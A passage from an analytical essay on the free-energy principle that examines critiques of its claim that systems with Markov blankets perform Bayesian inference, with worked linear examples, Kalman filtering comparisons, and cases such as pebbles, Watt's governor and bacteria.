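- dμ/dt = −2μ − b + noise

Across all the moments when the blanket state is 2, the external state averages −1, so its rate of change averages −2(−1) − 2 = 0. Aguilera and colleagues call this the average flow.

The rate of change of the average external state is a different quantity from the average flow. The expected external state is −b/2, where b is the blanket state, so it changes whenever b does. When b is 2, it falls at an average rate of 2, so the expected external state rises from −1 toward zero at an average rate of 1, even though the average flow is zero.

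The average flow loses information because it mixes moments with different histories. A ferry that shuttles across a river passes the midpoint equally often in each direction, so its average velocity there is zero, even though it never stops there. The bank it last left determines which way it is going.

The first half of the theorists' argument relates the average flow of the external state to the slope of free energy. The second half uses the synchronization map to derive the motion of the expected internal state from that of the expected external state. The two halves connect only if the expected external state moves at the average flow. Aguilera and colleagues call this assumption 3\* and trace it to two earlier works, including Friston's 2019 monograph, that use one symbol for both the average flow and the motion of the expected state.

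They test the assumption in linear models where each variable decays toward its average and the variables influence one another weakly. To a first approximation, the blanket's influence on the outside enters the rate of change of the average and the average flow with opposite signs. Noise in the blanket affects only the rate of change of the average. So the two agree only if there is no noise and the blanket has no effect on the outside, as with an agent that watches the world without acting on it.

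Aguilera and colleagues also simulate a system with two external, two internal, one sensory and one active variable, and with couplings of 0.1 in either direction. They compare the true expected external state with a variable that moves at the average flow. The true expected state fluctuates around its long-run value, while the other variable drifts like a random walk. The two still diverge when the noise is a hundred times weaker and the blanket no longer affects the outside. This is a severe test, because adding up a rate over time also accumulates every small error in it.

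In their two-variable example, the external state y and the blanket state b follow dy/dt = −y + 1.2b and db/dt = −y − b, plus noise, so the system tends to spiral in toward zero. When b is 1, the expected external state is about 0.05. The average flow is +1.15, away from zero, but the expected external state changes at an average rate of −0.05, toward zero. Judging the system by its average flow would therefore lead to the mistaken conclusion that y diverges.

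### Inference only on average

The theorists can drop assumption 3\* and claim only that the average flow points down the slope of free energy, so the system behaves *on average* as if it were minimizing free energy. Aguilera and colleagues call this weaker reading 3\*\* and associate it with the reply to Biehl and colleagues.

They object that the synchronization map relates average states, so the weaker reading needs a new map to relate average flows. They derive one for linear systems and find that it differs from the slope of σ. Their more serious objection is that an average flow need not describe what any system does. They compare using the average flow to saying that the organisms in a population maximize, on average, the number of genes they pass on. Even if that were true, it would tell us little about what one animal will do next, which depends on its history.

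In the three-number example without solenoidal flow, the weaker reading is trivially true because the theorem equates two quantities that are both zero. The internal state's average flow is zero for every blanket state, and the slope of free energy at the expected internal state is also zero because free energy is lowest there.

### The replies

*Physics of Life Reviews* published the critique with several commentaries, and the commentators who defend the principle accept most of the mathematics. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, agree that the average of the flow is not the flow of the average. They blame an "unfortunate notational choice" in a 2020 paper by Parr, Da Costa and Friston, and deny that the principle ever needed assumption 3\*. They add that the principle does not settle whether systems really minimize free energy or we can merely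 describe them as doing so.

That reply defends the principle but gives up the argument at issue here. If the principle doesn't settle whether a system really descends free energy, it can't show that the system's changes are inferences in any sense beyond being describable that way.

Heins (2022), in *Particular flows and attracting sets*, uses the same precision matrix as the three-number example. He agrees that the average flow of internal states doesn't generally follow the slope of free energy. But he finds that if the external state stays fixed and no solenoidal flow links it to the blanket, the resting point of the blanket and internal states always lies on the line of expected internal states, where free energy is lowest for the given blanket state. This holds with or without solenoidal flow between the blanket and internal states.

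For example, suppose the external state stays at 3. The blanket state then settles around −2 and the internal state around 1, which is the expected internal state for a blanket state of −2. Heins regards this as a stronger basis for describing the motion as inference, because it also applies away from the expected internal state.

His result establishes little about movement beyond where it ends. The encoded belief is centred on 1 and stays there however long the outside remains at 3. A statistician who kept watching the blanket's motion, and who considered that the outside might have stopped moving, would eventually work out that the outside was at 3. The internal state's equation doesn't let evidence build up in this way.

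Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, also calls the critique mathematically correct, but answers that linear systems are the wrong ones to examine. On average, a linear system settles to one fixed point, so it "matches" a most likely state but never has to track one that moves. He expects the principle to be most informative about nonlinear or chaotic systems, and conjectures that a version based on paths would restore its explanatory power.

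This is a reasonable thing to say about a general theory. But the encoded belief exactly matches the posterior in Gaussian steady states, and the standard examples of those are linear systems with Gaussian noise. If linear systems are uninteresting, the theorists' strongest results are largely about the systems that interest them least.

Aguilera and his co-authors responded in *From the free energy principle to a confederation of Bayesian mechanics* (2023). They describe their target as one of several technical theories now called Bayesian mechanics. Apart from the technical review, they think their main contribution was showing how useful it is to base criticism on specific models. So neither side now defends assumption 3\*, and the critics don't claim to have refuted every version of the principle.

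### Free energy after a surprise

Da Costa and colleagues offer a different kind of evidence about how the states change over time. They start simulated systems in an improbable blanket state and draw the other states from their usual distribution given that blanket state. In a system with two external, two blanket and two internal variables, free energy sometimes rises in individual runs, but its average over many runs falls steadily. They call this overall decrease the essence of the free-energy principle.

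In another simulation, with separate sensory and active states, the average free energy doesn't fall monotonically. Da Costa and colleagues explain that a system without noise moves along contours of equal probability for the whole system. These contours cross those of free energy, so free energy oscillates forever between a maximum and a minimum. In a noisy system, average free energy can rise briefly when solenoidal flow dominates.

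Temporary rises in free energy are not much of a problem for the theory. Which part of free energy falls matters more. Free energy is the sum of the improbability of the system's own states and the divergence between the encoded belief and the posterior, and only a fall in the divergence would mean that the beliefs had improved.

One can calculate both parts exactly for the three-number example without solenoidal flow. Suppose the blanket state starts at 4, four standard deviations from its average. The table gives averages over all runs and omits the same constant as before.

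| Time | Divergence of belief from posterior | Improbability of b and μ | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 8.50 | 9.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.59 | 5.89 | 6.48 |
| 0.6 | 0.65 | 4.03 | 4.69 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 1.57 | 2.11 |
| Long run | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |

Free energy falls throughout, but the beliefs get worse before they recover, because the internal state lags behind the blanket as the blanket returns to normal. The beliefs end up no better than they began, so the whole drop of 7.5 in free energy comes from the system's return to more probable states.

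Da Costa and colleagues give essentially this explanation when they write that the fall occurs because regions of high density have low free energy. The simulations show that these systems recover from disturbances, as a bead on a spring does. This recovery matters for the theory's account of control, but it is not evidence that the systems learn from the disturbances.

### Using the whole history

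A direct way to test whether a system updates its beliefs is to compare it with one that does. Bayesian filtering applies Bayes' rule to a hidden state that changes over time, alternating between prediction and correction.

Suppose the bacterium's rich surroundings have a 20 percent chance of turning poor between readings, and poor ones have a 5 percent chance of turning rich, which keeps them rich 20 percent of the time overall. After one active reading, the probability of rich is 0.6. The filter first predicts the probability of rich at the next reading: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.5. If the receptor is active again, Bayes' rule raises this to 0.86. Using only the present reading would give 0.6 both times.

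The belief encoded by the expected internal state is of this second kind, because it depends only on the present blanket state.

For the three-number example, the best possible estimate of the external state uses the whole history of the blanket and internal states. Engineers know the solution for linear systems as the Kalman–Bucy filter. Here its estimate m changes according to

dm/dt = −2m − b − 0.236 × (db/dt − predicted db/dt),

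where the predicted rate is −m − 2b − μ. The first two terms are the prediction, since they copy the way the external state itself moves. The last term is the correction. If the blanket state falls faster than predicted, the external state is probably higher than the filter thought, so the estimate goes up.

The internal state follows dμ/dt = −2μ − b + noise. Its first two terms are the same as the filter's, but it has noise where the filter has a correction. The internal state is a second copy of the external state, driven by the same blanket state, but it has its own noise.

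In the filter, an error is a movement of the blanket that the estimate didn't predict, and the internal state doesn't respond to such errors. A free-energy theorist could reply that the internal state still has a correction, because −2μ − b equals −2(μ + b/2), and μ + b/2 is the gap between the mean of the encoded belief and the mean of the posterior. But the external state's equation contains the same term, with η in place of μ, and nobody thinks that the external state is correcting a belief about itself.

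The filter's average squared error is √20 − 4, or about 0.472. The posterior given the present blanket state has an error of 0.5, and the actual internal state, read through the synchronization map, has an error of 1.0. Half of that last error comes from noise in the external state and half from noise in the internal state. An observer who ran the internal state's equation without its noise term, alongside the system, would also reach 0.5.

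By using the blanket's history, the filter improves on the present blanket state by only about 6 percent, but the size of this improvement depends on how quickly the external state changes. If the external state's flow and the variance of its noise are both reduced by the same factor, the external state changes more slowly, but the steady-state density stays the same, and so do the synchronization map and every encoded belief.

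| Speed of the external state | Error from the present blanket state | Error of the best filter |
|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 0.50 | 0.472 |
| 10 times slower | 0.50 | 0.348 |
| 100 times slower | 0.50 | 0.164 |
| 1,000 times slower | 0.50 | 0.059 |

When the external state changes slowly, many noisy observations bear on nearly the same state, and a good reasoner combines them. Much of what an animal needs to know, such as where its nest is, changes slowly compared with its sensations. The theory's belief has a variance of 0.5 in every row, so in the last row it uses almost none of the available evidence. This seems to me more serious than the small difference in the original example, because it shows that we could not tell whether a system is filtering from any amount of information about the density.

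Da Costa and colleagues suggest adding each variable's velocity, acceleration and so on to the list of states, so that the present state contains some information about the recent past. Internal states could then encode beliefs about trajectories, as a Bayesian filter does. This works only if the variables change smoothly. In the three-number example, the blanket state has no well-defined velocity, because independent kicks move it at every instant.

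Some systems do filter. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (de Vries, 2026) proposes robots that minimize free energy by passing messages among the parts of an explicit probabilistic model. The designer builds the updating into the robot's mechanism, where an engineer could check it. Virgo and colleagues' consistency test checks each change of state for the same kind of updating in systems that nobody designed.

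### From states to paths

Free-energy theorists have increasingly turned from states to paths. In *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022), Friston and colleagues consider the most likely path of the internal and active states, rather than the most likely internal state for a given blanket state, and show that this path minimizes the free energy of beliefs about the external path. Ramstead and colleagues accordingly distinguish systems that track paths from those that track a moving most likely state and those that merely settle into a fixed one.

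This version avoids the confusion between the two averages. For a fixed set of runs that start from the same state, the rate of change of their average always equals the average of their rates of change. The two differed only because the theorists regrouped the runs at each moment by their current blanket state.

Markov blankets are also easier to find over paths than over states. Suppose that external states don't directly influence active or internal ones, that internal states don't directly influence sensory or external ones, and that every variable has its own noise. The internal and external paths are then independent given the blanket's path, as long as the starting states were also conditionally independent. According to Aguilera and colleagues, the same pattern of influences yields a blanket over states only for special parameter values. Heins and Da Costa (2022) respond to them in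 a separate commentary.

The three-number example doesn't have this wiring, because the inside and the outside both influence the same blanket variable. It has a blanket over states but not quite over paths. A filter that uses only the blanket's history has an error of 0.475, and adding the internal history reduces the error to 0.472.

Past evidence can count in the path version, and in the three-number example it counts exactly as it should. The inside and the outside obey the same equation and push the blanket equally hard, so their present states have the same average across all runs that share one blanket history up to the present. That average is the estimate a Bayesian filter would make from the blanket's history. So if the belief belongs to the average internal state *given the history*, the system is, on average, a perfect Bayesian filter of that history.

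But in every run, the internal state follows −2μ − b plus noise, without the filter's correction. The correction appears when an observer keeps only the runs with a particular blanket history. This discards runs in which the internal state pushed the blanket elsewhere, which shifts the average of the rest. The internal state in any one run still has an error of 1.0.

Making the belief depend on the whole internal path, instead of an average over runs, doesn't solve the problem. If the internal noise is negligible, the blanket's path can be recovered from the internal path, because b = −dμ/dt − 2μ. A map from internal paths to external ones could then do all the filtering, while the system only records its input, as a camera does. Also, an animal deciding what to do can use only the information about the past that its present state retains.

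The path version therefore addresses Aguilera and colleagues' mathematical objection better than it addresses the worry behind it. It lets the theorists describe average paths consistently without assuming a steady state. But the existence of a blanket over paths doesn't establish whether a system's present state has incorporated past evidence, which still depends on the system's particular equations.

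The theorists' more recent statements are consistent with this. In *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston, 2025), free energy is a function that decreases along the average path of an object, which guarantees stability. The paper stipulates that the divergence between the encoded belief and the posterior vanishes, and then treats descent on improbability as descent on free energy. In the three-number example, this stipulation removes the factor of two between the slopes of improbability and free energy. The paper calls the resulting inference a "useful explanatory fiction", which the object itself may or may not entertain.

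## Which systems would count as having beliefs

If theorists can ascribe an inference to an object that doesn't make it, they need a criterion for which objects do. The free-energy principle can't provide one alone because it applies so widely. *As One and Many*, for example, states it as a claim about any system that maintains a stable boundary, which includes a pebble. Some of the principle's users have therefore looked for an extra condition that separates organisms, or minds, from everything else. Others accept that the principle covers pebbles and use "belief" in a sense that applies to them too.

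### Pebbles and beaches

If having a Markov blanket is enough for inference, then a pebble infers. *Between pebbles and organisms* (van Es and Kirchhoff, 2021) calls this the pebble challenge. It counts the pebble's minerals as internal states, the pressure and temperature at the pebble's surface as sensory states, and effects such as the heat the pebble releases as active states.

Reversing the sign of the blanket state in the three-number example gives a crude model of such a pebble. Here η is the temperature of the air, b that of the pebble's surface and μ that of its core, each measured from its average. When the surface is 2 degrees warmer than usual, the core and the air are each 1 degree warmer on average. The synchronization map is again the identity, so the core's expected temperature encodes the exact posterior for the air temperature.

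Van Es and Kirchhoff report that Friston and Klaas Stephan anticipated the problem in 2007 and answered that a plant exchanges matter and energy with its environment, while a stone is largely at equilibrium. This difference doesn't stop the model pebble from counting as having beliefs, because the synchronization map depends only on the probability density, and the pebble has a suitable one at equilibrium. Nonequilibrium steady states also occur outside biology. Requiring active states doesn't exclude the pebble either, since its weight affects the pebbles next to it.

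In his 2019 monograph, Friston proposes a measure called information length, which is roughly how much a system's internal states vary. A pebble scores low. But van Es and Kirchhoff imagine a shingle beach, with its own blanket, in which every pebble responds a little differently to the waves and the weather. A large and varied enough beach might score as high as a bacterium. Information length therefore distinguishes systems only by degree, and it may not even separate all living things from nonliving ones.

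### Autonomy

Van Es and Kirchhoff's own proposal comes from enactivism. They call a system autonomous if its processes are operationally closed, meaning they support one another, and precarious, meaning they would stop without this support. They check for closure by drawing arrows between processes. In a cell, the arrows form a loop from metabolism to the membrane, to the exchange of matter with the outside, and back to metabolism. For a pebble, they consider the flow of water, the hard objects nearby, the pebble's transport and its abrasion. Water moves the pebble and movement wears it down, but the wear doesn't keep anything else going, so there is no loop.

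The comparison is slightly unfair, because the cell's processes build the cell while the pebble's mostly destroy it. A fairer list would include the bonds that hold the pebble's crystals together. But those bonds aren't precarious, since a pebble left in a drawer stays a pebble, whereas an active cell without nutrients eventually dies.

The two philosophers then try to express autonomy in the mathematics of Markov blankets, with limited success. A cell could be a blanket around smaller blankets, one for each organelle, but a beach is also a blanket around many pebbles. Coupling can't replace support either, because it runs in both directions and coupled systems may disrupt each other. Precariousness is harder still to express. In the theory, if one process stops, the processes that depend on it receive very improbable inputs and are likely to stop too, until the whole network has failed,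 but real networks can have backups. In *Tools for Thought*, van Es (2021) calls the results mixed and concludes that the formalism can't capture precariousness.

Autonomy is also a condition for being alive, and life and belief can exist without each other. An oak tree is autonomous, and a candle flame seems to be too, since its heat vaporizes wax and the burning vapour produces more heat. The simulated planners that Pezzulo and Sims describe don't produce themselves, but they use a stored model to compare actions before taking one.

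### Watt's governor

James Watt's governor was built to control the speed of a steam engine. The engine turns a vertical spindle that carries two metal balls on hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outward and the rising arms close the steam valve, which slows the engine. The philosopher Tim van Gelder used the governor in 1995 to argue that a system can act intelligently without representations. A computer doing the same job would measure the speed, compare it with a target and calculate a new valve setting. *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) suggests that people feel uncomfortable saying the governor represents anything mainly because its parts just push one another.

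Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, rewrite the governor in terms of active inference, the free-energy account of action, on which agents act to make their sensations match their predictions. They begin with the engineers' equation for the engine:

I dω/dt = k cos ψ − G

Here ω is the engine's speed, ψ is the angle of the arms from the vertical, G is the load, k is a constant and I is the flywheel's moment of inertia (its resistance to changes in speed). The steam's push, k cos ψ, weakens as the arms rise. It balances the load at an angle ψ₀, where cos ψ₀ = G/k. Near that angle, the equation is approximately

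dω/dt = −(k/I) sin ψ₀ (ψ − ψ₀).

The aim is to get the same equation from free energy:

1. Treat the arm angle ψ as the governor's observation, and suppose that it equals a hidden state x plus noise.
2. Suppose that x tends to return to ψ₀ at a rate α, again with noise. Together with the first step, this is the governor's generative model.
3. Write down the free energy of an estimate m of the hidden state. If m is not expected to move, this is half of π_z(ψ − m)² + π_w α²(m − ψ₀)², plus a constant. The precisions π_z and π_w are the inverse variances of the two kinds of noise.
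4. Let both the estimate and the action move down the slope of free energy.
5. Assume that α is very large. The estimate then goes almost immediately to ψ₀, and the action changes in proportion to −π_z(ψ − ψ₀).
6. Set π_z to k/I and the effect of action on the angle to sin ψ₀. The equation for action is now the same as the engine's equation.

The fifth step makes this a strange kind of inference. For a given arm angle, the estimate with the lowest free energy is a weighted average of ψ and ψ₀. Suppose both precisions are 1, the balancing angle is 45 degrees and the arms are at 55. The estimate is then 54.9 degrees with α at 0.1, 50 with α at 1, and 45.1 with α at 10. The governor's equation requires a very large α, so the governor's "belief" about the angle hardly changes with the observed angle. The governor acts because the estimate and the observed angle differ, and they differ until the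 arms return to the balancing angle.

Setting the precision to k/I implies that a heavier flywheel makes the governor's sensor noisier, but the flywheel's weight doesn't make the arms any harder to read. The goal also depends on the load. If the load doubles, cos ψ₀ doubles and the engine settles at a speed about 29 percent lower. On the active-inference description, this lower speed is a new goal that the governor reaches perfectly, whereas an engineer would regard the drop in speed as a limitation of the governor.

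Baltieri and colleagues conclude that looking for this generative model inside the governor would be a category mistake. The noise terms and the large α represent a scientist's uncertainty and assumptions, and no part of the machine corresponds to them. They compare attributing the model to the governor to saying that an electron calculates its distance from another electron before applying a force. They note that one could equally treat the engine as an agent that controls its observations of the governor. Because virtually any system can be described this way, they think such descriptions may explain little about cognition, but they still value them as a mathematical tool that connects control theory, cybernetics and neuroscience.

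Successfully describing a system in terms of inference is not evidence that the system contains a model, though some systems, such as simulated planners, do contain one.

### Mere and adaptive active inference

In *The Markov blankets of life* (2018), Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues ask whether the blanket formulation is too broad, since it also applies to coupled pendulums such as Huygens's clocks. They distinguish "mere" active inference, which any system with a blanket performs, from "adaptive" active inference, which requires a system to modulate its sensorimotor coupling, or how its sensations and actions affect each other. Van Es and Kirchhoff explain that organisms need this ability to monitor and predict disturbances that could push a vital quantity, such as body temperature, out of bounds.

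A bacterium plausibly qualifies. It changes direction more often when food is getting scarcer, and it adjusts the sensitivity of its receptors to suit the background level. The governor's linkage never changes, so the governor performs only mere active inference. But an engineer could add a device that adjusts the linkage whenever the speed fluctuates too much. Self-tuning controllers work roughly this way, and few people would say that the tuning gives them beliefs.

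Kirchhoff and colleagues intend their distinction to identify autonomous systems, not systems with beliefs. They warn against concluding that an organism encodes or represents its environment from the claim that it *is* a model of that environment. The 2021 paper treats the ability to modulate coupling as only a contingent feature of autonomous systems.

### Inert, conservative and strange particles

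*Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* sorts systems, which it calls particles, by their wiring and their noise:

- An *active* particle has active states, and an *inert* one has none.
- A *conservative* particle is an active one with negligible noise in its own states, so it follows its most likely path. A *dissipative* particle is noisy.
- A *strange* particle is a conservative one whose active states don't directly influence its internal states. In an *ordinary* particle they do.

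Friston and his co-authors say that the first distinction rules out panpsychism, the view that mind is everywhere. They argue that internal states are hidden behind the blanket, so nobody could observe whether an inert particle minimizes free energy. But the particle could do so unobserved, and their own equations describe its most likely internal path as a Bayesian filter. If van Es and Kirchhoff are right about the pebble's active states, it isn't inert in this sense anyway.

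The paper suggests that all large objects may be conservative, because random fluctuations average out. Conservative particles look as if they seek information and preferred sensations, where "preferred" again means "probable". Their noisy surroundings don't, which gives theorists a reason to call the organism, rather than its environment, the agent. But the criterion favours the wrong systems. A pebble meets it better than a swimming bacterium does, because molecular noise hardly affects the pebble, while random collisions turn the bacterium off course within seconds.

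A strange particle doesn't directly sense its own actions, so the belief it encodes is about its actions as well as the external states. In the paper's example, a fish appears to an observer to be searching for food. The fish itself believes that something is propelling it through the water and, fortunately, bringing food to its mouth, and its movements make this belief come true. According to the paper, a fish could learn to associate particular neural signals with their effects and so become aware that it controls its movements.

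The governor, van Gelder's example of a system without representations, also appears to be strange, which would put it in the same category as people. Let the load be the external state, the engine's speed the sensory state, the position and motion of the arms the internal states, and the valve opening the active state. In the standard equations, the valve affects the arms only by changing the engine's speed, so the arms don't directly sense the valve. If noise is negligible, the path of the speed can be calculated from the path of the arms, and the load can then be calculated from the engine's equation. An internal path therefore corresponds to a belief about both the load and the valve.

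People differ from the governor in temporal depth, which is how far ahead a system's model reaches. Nothing in the governor corresponds to an observation it hasn't yet made. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* treats depth as a matter of degree and leaves the timescale deliberately vague. It describes chemotaxis, movement guided by chemical concentrations, as largely reflexive, and associates curiosity with a longer horizon. In one simulation, an agent looks at a picture of a face and has to work out whether it is upright, inverted or rotated. It makes eight eye movements, each to a place where it expects to learn a lot about which hypothesis is true. The programmers gave it the three hypotheses and a way to compare observations it hasn't yet made.

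### Whether the generality is a fault

Vicente Raja and colleagues criticized the principle's scope in *The Markov blanket trick* (2021). In Ramstead's paraphrase (*One person's modus ponens*, 2022), their main argument is that the principle applies only to systems with Markov blankets, so it doesn't apply to some interesting systems that lack them. They also argue that it is just one of several ways to model complex systems. Their main objection, that the principle covers too little, is almost the opposite of the pebble challenge.

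Ramstead replies that nearly all large systems do have blankets. He cites a proof by Sakthivadivel that the probability of finding one approaches 1 as the number of variables grows. The proof concerns weak blankets, which aren't completely sealed off from the outside. An index of how far a system is from having a strict blanket tends to zero as systems get larger. Ramstead thinks this weaker notion may help with shifting boundaries such as those of candle flames.

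This may save the principle's scope, but it makes the pebble challenge worse. If nearly everything large has a blanket, having one is almost no evidence that a system has beliefs. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2024), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, largely accept this. They want a method for modelling any physical thing. They write that anything coupled to another thing models it in a "very trivial sense", because one can read its states as estimates of the other's statistics. They suggest that "estimator" might be a better word than "belief", and say that a particle need not literally perform inference. They also call a particle's environment an agent that models the particle.

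Ramstead and colleagues compare the principle to calculus, but they disagree with critics who say it isn't special. They argue that it is mathematically dual to the method of maximum entropy, a way of choosing the least biased probability distribution that fits what is known.

A modelling method can be general without being faulty. Calculus describes the motion of both pebbles and pigeons, but explaining why only the pigeon can fly requires facts about wings. Similarly, determining which systems have beliefs requires facts beyond those that make a system an estimator. Ramstead and colleagues say that applying the free energy principle to a particular system depends mostly on the choice of generative model, so a difference between the pebble and the pigeon would have to appear there.

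### How the conditions sort four systems

The table applies five proposed conditions to the pebble, the governor, a bacterium and a human brain. "Error" means that a state can be wrong by some standard other than the system's present statistics, and "use" means that the system's success depends on how well its internal states match the world. The verdicts are this report's own unless the cell names a source.

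| Condition | Pebble | Governor | Bacterium | Brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | van Es and Kirchhoff: no | No, because its parts don't maintain one another | van Es and Kirchhoff: yes, as a single cell | Only as part of an organism |
| Temporal depth | None | None | *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*: short, for chemotaxis | *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*: long enough for curiosity |
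| Inferred action | No, if its active molecules touch its internal ones | Yes, if noise is negligible | Doubtful, because of molecular noise | *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*: yes |
| Error | No | Only by its designer's standard | Yes, if evolution sets the standard | Gładziejewski: yes, if it works by prediction |
| Use by the system | No | Yes, because the arm angle sets the valve | Yes, when it swims toward food | Gładziejewski: yes, if it works by prediction |

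The inferred-action criterion ranks the governor above the bacterium, which is a good reason to doubt that this criterion has much to do with belief. The governor also qualifies under the use criterion, but with more justification. Its arms regulate the engine only because their angle follows the engine's speed, and Baltieri and colleagues acknowledge that the angle is a "stand-in" for the speed in the philosopher William Bechtel's sense. Gładziejewski would still exclude the governor, because he also requires a state to work when what it stands for is absent, and the arms drop when the engine stops.

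Temporal depth sorts the four systems roughly as most people would, but a long horizon isn't directly visible from outside. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) suggests a way to test for something similar. It describes the governor as being a model from an observer's point of view, and systems such as brains as having one. Having a model may matter for imagination and for thinking about what might have happened. Scientists are justified in saying that a system has a model if saying so leads to testable predictions they wouldn't otherwise have made.

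The governor fails this test because we can already predict what it does from its mechanical equations. It isn't obvious whether a bacterium would pass. If one chemical reliably appears shortly before another, a cell with a model of this sequence might prepare for the second as soon as it detects the first. A fixed reflex could produce the same behaviour, so a biologist would also have to reverse the order of the chemicals and see whether the cell itself changes its response, rather than only its descendants after many generations of selection.
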